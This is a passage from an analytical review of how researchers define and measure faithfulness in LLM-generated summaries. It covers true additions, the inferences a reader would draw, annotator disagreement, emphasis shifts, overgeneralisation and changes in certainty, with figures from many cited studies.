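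Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a far higher share of true additions in summaries of the same kind of article. They and three graduate students labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 summaries by BART, a model from 2019. The articles supported 1,921 of these entities, and another 55 misused details from the article. The remaining 862 were additions, of which 441 (51%) were true and 421 were false or could not be confirmed by the annotators. In one true addition, the summary identifies the article's "Mr Juncker" as European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker.

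The two studies' results differ partly because Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, while Cao and colleagues judged individual entities. A summary that adds a correct title and a wrong number is false under the first method, but counts as one true addition and one false one under the second. This can't be the full explanation, because Cao and colleagues found only about one addition per summary on average. Even with two additions, each with an even chance of being true, both would be true a quarter of the time, well above one in nine. BART was also a stronger model, and Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as true only if all three annotators agreed.

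The Juncker example also shows that E needs a date. His title was right when the article appeared, but he left office in 2019. A model summarising the article today might call him the "former" president, which is true now, though he was still president at the time of the events described.

### Explanations in medical summaries

Some summaries have to add information to serve their purpose. In *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), three language models rewrote 115 abstracts of clinical trials in plain language, and two fifth-year medical students marked what the models had added. One trial tested botulinum toxin for neck pain in chronic whiplash. GPT-4's summary explained that whiplash is an injury caused by a hard jerk of the head, and the students accepted this addition as correct.

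They also counted "wisdom teeth" as an addition, because the abstract uses "third molars". Under VeriGray's definition this would be a supported paraphrase, since knowing that the two terms are synonyms is knowledge of language. The two datasets therefore differ in what counts as an addition, apart from whether additions are acceptable.

Both students judged 75 of the summaries. Their kappa was 0.65 for whether a sentence contained an addition and 0.86 for whether an addition was correct. The second figure covers only the 48 additions that both students had spotted, which were probably the clearest ones. Joseph and colleagues used a version of kappa that ignores class balance, so neither figure is comparable with the Cohen's kappas above.

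At least one student found a non-factual addition in 31.3% of GPT-4's summaries, 38.3% of Llama-2's and 7.0% of those by Alpaca, a smaller open model. All three models date from 2023. Alpaca's rate was lowest largely because it copied much of the abstract and simplified little. Not all of the additions were false. One GPT-4 summary ended by suggesting that a morphine injection could help a grandparent with arthritis. The student who rejected this conceded that it was "technically true" but considered it bad advice. The rates therefore include bad advice as well as false statements.

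People who write such summaries add a lot too. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) studied 200 plain-language summaries that researchers wrote of their own work, mainly for Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews of medical evidence. Expert annotators classed 44% of the 2,740 sentences as explanations that go beyond the abstract, and could not match 66% of these to anything in it. That is about 800 sentences, or four per summary, so a strict annotator comparing each summary with its abstract would mark most of the summaries unfaithful.

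Many of these sentences probably came from the full review rather than from background knowledge. Of the 1,213 explanations, 512 described methods or results, which a textbook could not have supplied. An annotator who had the full review would find support for them, so whether a statement counts as faithful or as an addition can depend on which document is used as the source. The annotators also found it hard to separate explanations from simplified source content, with a kappa of 0.43.

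### Whether true additions should count as unfaithful

Readers normally take a summary as a report of what the source contains, so someone who reads about Nicklaus's six Masters wins may cite the article for them. That mistake does little harm, but it is more serious when it matters who said something. If a witness statement mentions a meeting without dating it, and a summariser adds the correct date from news reports, the witness will seem to confirm the date. Additions that merely identify someone can be defended on the grounds that readers do not attribute every word to the source. Few people would conclude from Juncker's title that the article discussed his job. This defence does not cover facts that might be in dispute.

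A strict rule also makes summaries easier to check. A reader can verify a faithful summary using only the source, but has to search elsewhere to verify an addition. VeriGray's annotators had to find and save web pages, and Cao and colleagues classed an addition as non-factual if they found no evidence for or against it. Most additions are public facts that take a minute to look up, but the reader has to know which ones to check, and "the 2013 shortlist" would look as trustworthy as "the 2014 shortlist".

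Even accurate outside knowledge can make a summary of some documents misleading. If a confidential memo leaves a takeover target unnamed and a summariser fills in the name from press rumours, readers will think that the memo confirms the rumour. A summariser may also add later facts to a summary of an old document, where they do not belong. Other documents are deliberately counterfactual. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tests whether models' own view of the facts affects how faithfully they put factual, counterfactual and fictional data into words. Such documents may be unusual, and users can give special instructions for them, but only if someone knows what a document is before the model summarises it. This is often not the case when a system processes thousands of files.

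But additions also help people understand. A patient who doesn't know what whiplash is gains little from a faithful summary that leaves the word unexplained. In practice, though, allowing a model to add true statements also allows it to add false ones, because it produces both in the same way. Cao and colleagues tried to separate the two by training a summariser with a penalty for entities that their classifier judged non-factual. The share of entities classed as factual rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and the share classed as true additions rose slightly, from 21.4% to 24.0%. This is encouraging, but the same classifier supplied both the penalty and the final score. When they tested it against human labels, only 61% of the entities it classed as true additions really were.

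Defenders of additions also point out that everyone reads with background knowledge, so a rule against using it is impossible to follow. This argument is persuasive for the green jacket, because a reader who knows golf learns from the article itself that Nicklaus won six Masters, and the summary only spells this out for everyone else. It is less persuasive for the Booker date, because a reader can understand everything in the article without working out the year. It is least persuasive for the definition of whiplash, because the abstract presupposes the definition and gives no information about it.

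Whether to count a true addition as unfaithful is best decided by what the reader asked for. VeriGray prompted the models to stick to the passage, so true additions depart from the task, and labelling them unfaithful is appropriate. *FACTPICO* prompted for plain language, which calls for explanations, so the label there should depend on whether an explanation is correct. If the request leaves the matter open, it is safer to label additions unfaithful by default, because readers can't tell which statements came from outside the source. A summariser can avoid much of the problem by marking what it adds, as editors do when they put a missing first name in square brackets.

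Instructions to LLM judges vary in the same way. The prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), for checking facts extracted from a document, counts as hallucinated any statement that is true only through outside knowledge. The prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) lets a model use its own knowledge except in tasks that have to rely on the given text, and it names summarisation as one of them. Even this more flexible rule would not suit a plain-language medical summary, which has to rely on the text and also explain it.

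### How detectors treat true additions

In VeriGray's main test, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% as a detector, and 83.6% when it also received passages from web pages. In the earlier version, the figures were 80.0% and 81.4%. According to the revision note for *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, the results changed because the annotations did, so the gain of about two points comes from corrected labels rather than a better detector. The best specialised detector in the earlier version, Lynx 70B, scored only 67.2%.

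Both of GPT-5's scores may be too high. It was one of the five models whose disagreements prompted the annotators to reconsider a label, which could have shifted the labels towards its own verdicts. The annotators also collected the web pages used as evidence, but a detector in ordinary use would have to find its own.

These scores leave out the Out-Dependent sentences, which are the true additions. In a separate analysis of all the classes, the detectors rarely recognised these sentences, even though their prompt defined them, and mostly labelled them as supported by the document. When GPT-5 had the web pages, its Out-Dependent labels were correct more often, but it found no larger a share of these sentences.

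One possible reason is that a model fills the gap in the source with its own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much judges rely on their own knowledge by replacing the reference answers to quiz questions with wrong ones and asking models to grade strictly by the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It often rejected answers that matched the reference because the reference conflicted with its own knowledge. When the replacement agreed with a judge's existing beliefs, the drop almost disappeared.

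This does not fully explain GPT-5's behaviour. Its accuracy fell by less than three points in every version of the test that Lee and colleagues report, so it can follow a reference that contradicts its knowledge. But a true addition does not conflict with the source, so a judge that can identify such contradictions may still fail to detect that it has supplied a missing step itself, as a golf fan might with the green jacket.

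In question answering, judges can make the opposite mistake and flag correct answers. In the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 flagged most of the factually correct answers when given a faithfulness-style instruction. The effect was strongest for answers by the small model Mistral-7B, where GPT-5.4's kappa with the human labels was 0.02 under that instruction and 0.62 under a factual-correctness instruction. The human labels were fairly reliable, with a kappa of 0.81 between two annotators on the third of the answers that both labelled.

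To test whether additions were the cause, Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from a set of answers and had them judged again under the faithfulness instruction. The share of correct answers flagged as hallucinated fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so additions caused more than half of the flags, but not all. A further experiment with GPT-5-mini ruled out prompt wording as the main explanation. A more detailed faithfulness instruction did not bring the model's verdicts closer to the human labels, and a shorter correctness instruction worked as well as the long one.

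The short references probably explain much of the contrast with VeriGray, since additions are easier to notice against a short text. In a full article about golf, an added Masters win fits the surrounding text so well that a judge can easily assume the article states it. The two studies also used different models and instructions, and Valjakka and colleagues had no human labels for reference support. Their results show that true additions can trigger a judge's warnings, but not how accurately a judge applies a strict rule to summaries.

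## Inferences that a reader would draw

An inference starts from something in the source and goes a step further, whereas a true addition brings in knowledge from outside the source. Koupaee and colleagues give the example of a news article about a boy "rescued by his parents from the pit" before firefighters arrived. In the summary, his parents "jumped in" and pulled him to safety. They may well have jumped in, but they could also have lowered a ladder or reached down from the edge. Whether the summary is faithful depends on how strongly the source has to support an inference.

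### Three standards of support

Under the strictest standard, logical entailment, a source supports a statement only if the statement is true in every situation consistent with the source. The article is consistent with the parents using a ladder, so it does not entail that they "jumped in".

Under a typical-reader standard, a summary statement is faithful if an ordinary person who read the source would conclude that it is most likely true. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) credits this definition to Dagan and colleagues, who proposed it in 2006 for research on textual inference. Readers can use common background knowledge. "Jumped in" is a close call here because some readers will picture the parents climbing into a deep hole, while others will notice that the article doesn't state the method.

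The most lenient standard requires only that a statement be plausible given the source. Summaries saying "jumped in" and "stayed at the edge and used a ladder" can both pass even though they contradict each other, so plausibility alone is too weak a test of faithfulness.

Causal links show the same differences. Suppose that a source lists two facts without connecting them, and the summary joins them with "because".

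| Source | Summary | Entailed? | Would a typical reader conclude it? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents rescued a boy from a pit | The boy had been in the pit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parents rescued a boy from a pit | They jumped in | No | Readers may split | Yes |
| A flood damaged a bridge on Monday. The council closed it on Tuesday | The council closed the bridge because of the damage | No | Yes | Yes |
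| A factory closed in March. The local school had fewer pupils in September | The school lost pupils because the factory closed | No | Probably not | Yes |

The two summaries with "because" have the same form, but they get different labels under the typical-reader standard because people know more about why councils close bridges than about why a particular school shrinks.

Annotators need background knowledge even to apply entailment, which looks like the most precise of the three standards. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) describes a source that gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a summary that puts the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy at 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these films make up the trilogy, and the source specifies the theatrical edition for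 only one of them. Koupaee and colleagues call it "logically valid" to deduce from a street festival that some streets will close, although the organisers could use streets that are already closed to traffic. People who call a statement entailed often mean that a sensible reader would conclude it, and the same looseness could affect VeriGray's "implicitly supported" class.

### The generic hearer

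Rashkin and colleagues tried to base a definition on readers' judgement. Their framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of tables. A sentence *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*".

Annotators apply the definition in two steps. They first read the summary without the source and decide whether they can understand it, so that the source can't help them guess what a vague phrase means. If they can, they then see the source and fail the summary if any detail in it is unsupported.

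The words "according to" make the test stricter than asking what readers believe. A reader may be fairly sure that the parents jumped into the pit and still hesitate to say "according to the article, they jumped in". Rashkin and colleagues also told annotators to make no further assumptions. In one of their training examples, a document dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904, and an answer of "late 1904" fails.

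The definition still leaves open how confident the hearer must be. AIS comes close to entailment if the hearer must be certain, but it allows many ordinary inferences if moderate confidence is enough. Rashkin and colleagues accept this and let users of the framework decide how much confidence to require.

A harder problem is that no annotator is a generic hearer. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators differ in culture and expertise, and one of their examples shows how this could matter. A newspaper's summary says that Blackpool, an English football club, is bottom of the Championship and likely to be relegated. The article says that Blackpool is a Championship club and is expected to play in League One next season. Readers who know that League One is the division below can infer the relegation, while others may find no support for it. Neither group can infer that the club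 is bottom, because more than one club is relegated each year. The annotators marked the whole summary as unsupported, which was correct under AIS regardless of what they knew about football.

The study offers little direct evidence on how much culture matters. All nine annotators worked in one team in Hyderabad, India, and had the same training. Five of them judged each item, and on news summaries their Krippendorff's alpha for support was 0.69. A team with a different background might have agreed equally well on different labels.

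Rashkin and colleagues compared the annotators with two of the researchers on 50 summaries and 50 answers. Most disagreements involved vague wording, and the researchers tended to be stricter. For example, the annotators accepted an answer about a charity that the musician John Mayer founded, but the researchers rejected it, probably because the sentence about its founding gives only his surname. The researchers had more time and could discuss their verdicts, so the difference may reflect closer reading as well as expertise.

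### Asking more people

If annotators disagree about an inference, one remedy is to ask more people. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether this would reveal a single answer. They took 500 pairs of short sentences from five datasets and showed each pair to 50 crowdworkers, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

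If the workers disagreed only because of random noise, their ratings for a pair should cluster around one value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. For about 20% of the pairs, the flexible model found a substantial second cluster. Where the two models differed, the flexible one usually predicted the ratings set aside better, so most of the extra clusters reflected real differences of opinion. In one pair, people split over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

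Most pairs did show a consensus. For the others, extra votes make the majority verdict more stable but don't make readers agree more. If 60% of readers accept an inference, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators will accept it 65% of the time, and a majority of 51 will 93% of the time. Two randomly chosen readers will still agree only 52% of the time.

More context did not improve agreement either. In a smaller experiment, the variance of people's ratings was 0.34 when they judged single words, 0.41 when they judged the same words in sentences, and 0.56 when they judged a sentence against a full paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this as exploratory, partly because longer texts take more effort and so produce more careless answers. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that annotators who read a whole article will agree better about inferences.

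Pavlick and Kwiatkowski wanted natural judgements, so they kept the main experiment's instructions brief. This limitation matters for summaries because some workers may have placed the slider in the middle whenever the second sentence did not strictly follow, while others rated what they would ordinarily assume. A clear rule might reduce the disagreement between these two groups, but it would probably help less with swatting, where people disagree about what the word means.

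### Circumstantial inference in conversations

Readers draw inferences from conversations because speakers leave out what they both know. The philosopher Paul Grice described this in his maxim of quantity, by which cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A summariser that repeats only what the speakers said may miss what they were talking about.

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) uses the term "circumstantial inference" for a conclusion that rests on indirect evidence in a conversation. In one dialogue, Greg calls Betsy "honey", says he has to work late and asks her to collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which nobody in the conversation says but most readers would assume.

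The inference in another of their examples has less support. Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton a daughter. "Honey" suggests a child here, although it suggests a partner in the first dialogue. Nothing in the quoted lines shows that Peyton is a girl, so a reader who accepts the parent–child relationship might still reject "daughter".

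Two linguists marked unsupported passages in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, and one of the researchers, also a linguist, sorted the errors. About 38% were circumstantial inferences, which people might defend. In summaries by BART, an older and smaller model, the share was 1%, and logical errors such as wrong verbs and inaccurate negations were much more common.

The linguists' instructions show how hard it is to write a rule for such cases. The instructions exempted "common knowledge" and any "logical inference", but required the linguists to mark information that relied on "external facts or deductions", so someone could accept "their son" under the exemption or reject it as a deduction.

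Simple automatic checks were less accurate on the newer summaries. When asked directly whether a summary was consistent, ChatGPT had a balanced accuracy of 73.0% on summaries by older models and 60.3% on those by GPT-4 and Alpaca. Its accuracy on the GPT-4 and Alpaca summaries rose to 70.3% when it was given examples and a separate prompt for each type of error, including circumstantial inference. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so current detectors may perform differently.

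Ferracane and colleagues argue that circumstantial inferences can be reasonable in casual conversation but have more serious consequences elsewhere. If a doctor and a patient discuss blood sugar, a summariser, like a typical reader, might infer that the patient has diabetes. But the doctor may only have been ordering a test, and the error could end up in the patient's medical record.

### Stories and the rewriting experiment

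Fiction is the hardest case because authors leave things unsaid on purpose. The film *Inception* ends with a spinning top that will fall if the hero is awake and spin forever if he is dreaming, and it stops before the audience finds out which. A summary in which the top is about to fall answers a question that the film leaves open.

Some inferences about stories are plainly wrong. In one story Subbiah and colleagues used, Daniel wakes in hospital, hears his father talking to doctors and police, and decides to stay quiet. In the summary, he agrees to go to rehab, which does not follow from his staying quiet. All three original annotators caught this error.

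Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, returned to the same 96 summaries to study the less obvious cases. Two of the researchers looked for sentences whose faithfulness depends on a reader's interpretation, which they call subjective. Some of these sentences stated what the author had only implied. Others added a small unstated detail, left out an important cause, or used words that only partly matched the story's meaning. Loose wording was the most common problem and stating what was implied was the least common, so most of the disputes came from the summariser's phrasing rather than from what the stories left open.

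Annotators disagreed about summaries written by people about as often as they did about those written by LLMs. Three graduate students summarised 15 of the stories, and three annotators judged each sentence. All three annotators agreed on 76% of the students' sentences and 73% of the LLMs' sentences about the same stories, a difference small enough to be chance.

Subbiah and colleagues then proposed replacing the yes-or-no label with a rewrite. An LLM receives the story, the summary and one sentence, and changes anything subjective in the sentence with as few edits as possible. If nothing needs changing, it repeats the sentence. The Ambiguity Rewrite Metric records whether the model changed the sentence, and researchers can also measure how many words changed and count the reasons the model gave. In one example, a summary mentions aliens where the story has only "strange" figures, and the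 model restores the story's wording.

Subbiah and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to test the rewrites. Three annotators saw either the original sentence or the rewrite within the summary and judged whether it was faithful. They then saw the other version and chose the better one.

| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators gave the same label | 36.4% | 57.4% |
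| At least two called it faithful | 20.5% | 89.4% |
| Annotators preferred this version | 23.1% | 76.9% |

Agreement rose by 21 percentage points, but this figure is imprecise. The percentages fit a sample of 44 originals and 47 rewrites, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 41 points.

Part of the gain may also come from the change in class balance. If each annotator had ignored the content and randomly called 29% of the originals and 80% of the rewrites faithful, roughly the shares in the table's second row, all three would have agreed on 38% of the originals and 52% of the rewrites. About two-thirds of the gain could therefore arise because annotators accepted most of the rewrites. The experiment is stronger evidence that the model can produce sentences people accept than that it removes the causes of disagreement.

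### Whether rewriting settles the dispute

Rewriting can settle a dispute over a sentence with two meanings, such as the one about Merkel and Brexit. When the dispute is over an inference, the rewrite usually removes the disputed part. Most people will accept that strange figures carried out the abduction, whether or not they accept that aliens did, so their agreement doesn't settle whether the original summary was faithful. The share of faithful sentences rose from 20.5% to 89.4%, which suggests that the rewrites often removed what was in dispute. If they had only clarified what the originals meant, many would have turned out to be clearly unfaithful.

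Rewriting a sentence to make it safer may help someone who wants a better summary, but it complicates measuring faithfulness, because the decision to rewrite already applies a convention about what to label unfaithful. The main version of the metric uses a strict convention, since its prompt instructs the model to rewrite details that are "reasonable but not explicitly stated".

The model and the prompt also affect how many sentences get rewritten. With that prompt, Claude rewrote 341 of the 568 sentences and GPT-4 rewrote 203. With a shorter prompt that mentioned only subjectivity, Claude rewrote 246 and GPT-4 rewrote 486. Claude's rewriting decisions matched the researchers' subjectivity labels with a higher balanced accuracy than its answers when given examples and a direct question (69.2% against 66.2%), but a lower macro F1 (0.53 against 0.62).

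### Strict and lenient views of inference

On the strict view, any conclusion that the source does not entail is the summariser's own. This matters most when the source's author had a reason not to draw it. An accident report may record that a driver had been drinking and that the car left the road, without connecting the two because the investigation is still open. If the summariser writes that the car left the road because the driver had been drinking, they assign blame that the report's author withheld, even though most readers would make the same connection.

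Small risks also add up, so a summary with many inferences may well contain a wrong one even if each is probably right.

People can't summarise without inferring, which is the basis for the lenient view. When a school board adds $500,000 to its music budget for instruments and teachers, a summary may say that it will invest more in music education. Koupaee and colleagues consider that inference too obvious to cause difficulty. A summariser that avoided all such inferences would mostly have to copy. Of the summaries that annotators in Rashkin and colleagues' study could understand, they judged 99.4% to be fully supported for a system that only copied sentences, and 87.2% for one that wrote its own. A strict rule can therefore reward copying, although some of the second system's failures were probably real errors.

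Researchers in textual inference had a similar argument two decades ago. As Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount, Zaenen and colleagues wanted a precise definition that limited the use of world knowledge, while Manning defended the judgements that untrained people naturally make. Later datasets mostly followed Manning. His approach is better suited to studying how people understand language than to checking summaries, because someone may rely on a summary without reading the source.

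Some current instructions to LLM judges are openly lenient. *COMPREHEND* (2026) includes a prompt for checking whether a general instruction is faithful to a more specific one, with the rule that "Implicit support counts fully". But the suggested score when all the details are only implied is "0.6 and above", out of 1, so two judges could follow the prompt and give the same text quite different scores.

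For ordinary documents, the typical-reader standard is the most sensible default, because an entailment standard would exclude conclusions that almost every reader would draw, and a plausibility standard would allow guesses. A stricter rule is justified for causes, motives and diagnoses, where a wrong inference can do harm, and for anything an author has deliberately left open. Summarisers can also mark an inference, for instance by calling Johnny "apparently their son", so that readers know it is not stated in the conversation.

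Guidelines also need examples that have already been judged, because "what a typical reader would conclude" is open to interpretation. Rashkin and colleagues had to set expectations even for names, such as whether annotators needed both a first name and a surname to identify someone.

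## Paraphrases that shift emphasis

A summary can mislead readers without adding or inferring anything. If a trial finds that a drug reduces heart attacks but increases strokes, a summary that mentions only the heart attacks contains only accurate statements, but its readers will think better of the drug than they should. This is called an emphasis shift, where the summary keeps to the source's facts but changes their scope, certainty, prominence or tone.

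### Six forms of emphasis shift

Many detectors split a summary into separate claims and look for support for each one. The table shows how such a check would handle six kinds of shift.

| Form | Source | Summary | Would the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider scope | Weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment for young people with type 2 diabetes | Yes, if it compares the limits of each claim |
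| Dropped hedge | Lung disease may explain a feature on a chest X-ray | Lung disease explains it | Yes, if it compares certainty |
| Detail made the headline | A council budget raises school spending by £20 million and ends free Sunday parking | The council is ending free Sunday parking | No |
| Evaluative word | Rail fares will rise by 4% | Rail fares will rise by a punishing 4% | Only if it treats "punishing" as a claim |
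| Lost context | Most Everest climbers never reach the top. But they leave rubbish. That's why an army team will go and collect it | Most Everest climbers never reach the top. That's why an army team will go and collect rubbish | Only if the claim spells out what "that" means |
| Omission | A drug reduces heart attacks and increases strokes | The drug reduces heart attacks | No |

The dulaglutide summary comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), the X-ray summary from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and the Everest summary from *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022). These three are slightly shortened, and the other three are invented.

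Widening the scope or dropping a hedge changes what a sentence asserts. A finding from a 26-week trial does not entail that a drug is safe, and "may explain" does not entail "explains". Checking each claim carefully should catch both changes, although people often think of them as matters of tone. The other four forms are harder to catch because each fact is in the source, and the change lies in a word of judgement or in how the facts are connected.

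Splitting a summary into claims can hide a shift in emphasis. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warns that the separate claims may all be true and still lose what the original text implied. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tests detectors for this weakness with summaries of television episodes and books, which an LLM rewrote so that each claim stayed correct but the claims together told an incorrect story.

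### Sentences and readers

The argument for calling such summaries faithful is that every summary has to select. A 100-word summary of a 2,000-word article leaves out most of it, which makes whatever remains more prominent. If every change of prominence counted as an error, no summary would be faithful. The right emphasis also depends on the reader, and someone who drives to church may reasonably want the parking news first.

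A source's emphasis may vary between sections. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields an LLM interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. A confident summary could therefore match a paper's abstract but overstate the result as described in its discussion section.

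The opposing argument is that people usually read summaries to learn what a source says without reading it, so a false belief does the same harm whether it came from a false sentence or a true one. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) defines content as misleading if it is correct but implies something false or unsupported. One example is a sentence saying that John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her. Readers will assume that the fight came first and probably that it caused the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading even though both halves are true.

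Chan and colleagues also show that requiring strict entailment does not solve the problem. "Tariffs for France will go up" entails that tariffs will go up for France or some other European countries. An annotator who checked only for entailment would have to pass the second statement, even though it makes readers think that other countries may be affected.

The two sides disagree about what an annotator should judge. If faithfulness is a property of sentences, the annotator compares each sentence with the source. If it is a property of what a reader learns, the annotator has to work out what someone would believe after reading the whole summary and compare that with the source. This second test differs from the typical-reader standard for inferences, which concerns what people would conclude from the source rather than from the summary.

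The argument from selection is a good reason not to penalise every change of emphasis, but it does not refute the reader-based view, because most omissions leave readers uninformed rather than misinformed. A summary of the drug trial can leave out the city where it took place without creating a false belief, but leaving out the strokes suggests that the drug has no serious drawback.

A more serious objection is that annotators would have to guess at other people's beliefs. Chan and colleagues suggest having an LLM list the conclusions readers are likely to draw, checking each against the evidence, and scoring the text by the share that pass. They have not tested this, and the list could include conclusions that few people would draw. A strictly logical check would also reject harmless conclusions. For example, people told that a central bank may raise interest rates reasonably conclude that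 it may not, although this does not follow logically.

### Overgeneralisation in summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the scientific texts they summarised: 200 abstracts from leading journals and 100 full medical articles. They classed a text as "generalized" if its conclusions did at least one of three things:

- described a whole category without a quantifier ("statins reduce heart attacks")
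- reported results in the present tense
- recommended an action

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The models' summaries of those abstracts contained one much more often. One prompt was just a request for a summary, and another included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
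| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Subtracting the abstracts' 20% from these percentages gives the study's headline figure, that three of these models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. For ChatGPT-4o with the simple prompt, the difference is 45 points because 48 summaries introduced a generalised conclusion and 3 removed one.

Telling the models to be accurate increased overgeneralisation in every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies made the models more likely to produce them, but they did not test this. They also compared some of the models with experts who summarise medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, and the LLM summaries had almost five times the experts' odds of containing a generalised conclusion.

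These figures measure changes in wording, some of which are slight. One abstract reports that, among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek's summary keeps the population and the comparison but changes "was" to "is", and the study lists it as an overgeneralisation. Few annotators would fail it under an ordinary faithfulness guideline, since most guidelines allow paraphrase. The dulaglutide summary is a much clearer error because it drops the dose, the time limit and the placebo and adds "safe". The study does not separate slight changes from serious ones, so its percentages are not rates of unfaithful summaries.

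The wording has a modest effect on readers. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 432 people rated how broadly 18 research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale. Each person saw some conclusions in a general form ("statins reduce…"), some in the past tense and some with a hedge. When their ratings were combined with 100 sets of LLM responses, the past tense scored 0.36 points lower than the general form, and hedged versions scored 0.30 lower.

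Psychologists rated the breadth of the general statements 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated it 0.48 points lower. An expert annotator may therefore find little wrong with a broad sentence that a layperson would take to cover nearly everyone. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the same statements as broader than laypeople did, and switching to the past tense lowered their ratings less than laypeople's, if at all. If models respond the same way when they judge summaries, they may overlook a change of scope, but Peters and colleagues did not test them as detectors.

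### Changes in certainty

Belem and colleagues studied how newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, handle hedges. They had the models rewrite single sentences from research papers and radiology reports, then used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. They did not tell the judge which sentence was the original, and they showed it each pair in both orders.

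When five models paraphrased scientific findings, between 38% and 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the original. Rewriting the findings as newspaper reports generally changed the certainty of more of them. Larger models also changed certainty, but they differed in whether they more often strengthened or weakened claims. On the newspaper task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings and strengthened 32% of all findings. GPT-5.4 changed 46% but strengthened only 15%, so it weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them.

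In tasks on whole abstracts, including summarising, five smaller models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims that could be matched to the source. They increased certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. This imbalance is better evidence of a real tendency than the overall rate, because a judge making random mistakes would report changes in both directions. But the researchers checked their whole-document method only on a small set of artificial rewrites, not against human ratings.

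For single sentences, the judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge therefore predicts the average rating at least as well as one person does, but neither predicts it very well.

Telling models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced changes on the newspaper task only from 64% to 42%. The two studies' findings on randomness conflict. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word, Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer generalised conclusions, whereas Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty. They measured different features in different models, so neither result supports a general rule.

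### Framing and sentiment

In *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), Pastorino and Moosavi examined 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, the most recent from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. They called a summary framed if it presented the story through an identifiable interpretation, for instance by using evaluative words, assigning blame or stressing one aspect. In their example, the human summary reports that a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A model's summary of the same article describes "a growing scandal".

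The researchers used a vote among three GPT models to classify each summary as framed or not, then adjusted the results using 320 summaries labelled by an expert. Journalists framed about 53% of their summaries of political stories and 31% of their summaries of health and science stories. The larger models that wrote summaries often had higher framing rates.

The adjustment narrows the differences between systems. The expert found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the GPT models flagged and in 16.3% of those they didn't, so every system's estimated rate must fall between these two figures. More importantly for faithfulness, the framing label describes only the summary. If an article calls the meat sales a scandal, a summary that does the same is both framed and faithful. To measure a shift in framing, the researchers would have had to label the articles too.

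*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) compares summaries with their sources. GPT-4o-mini labelled 1,000 news interviews, 1,000 Amazon reviews and four models' summaries of them as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from its source's in 21.9% of cases. For interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions. For reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

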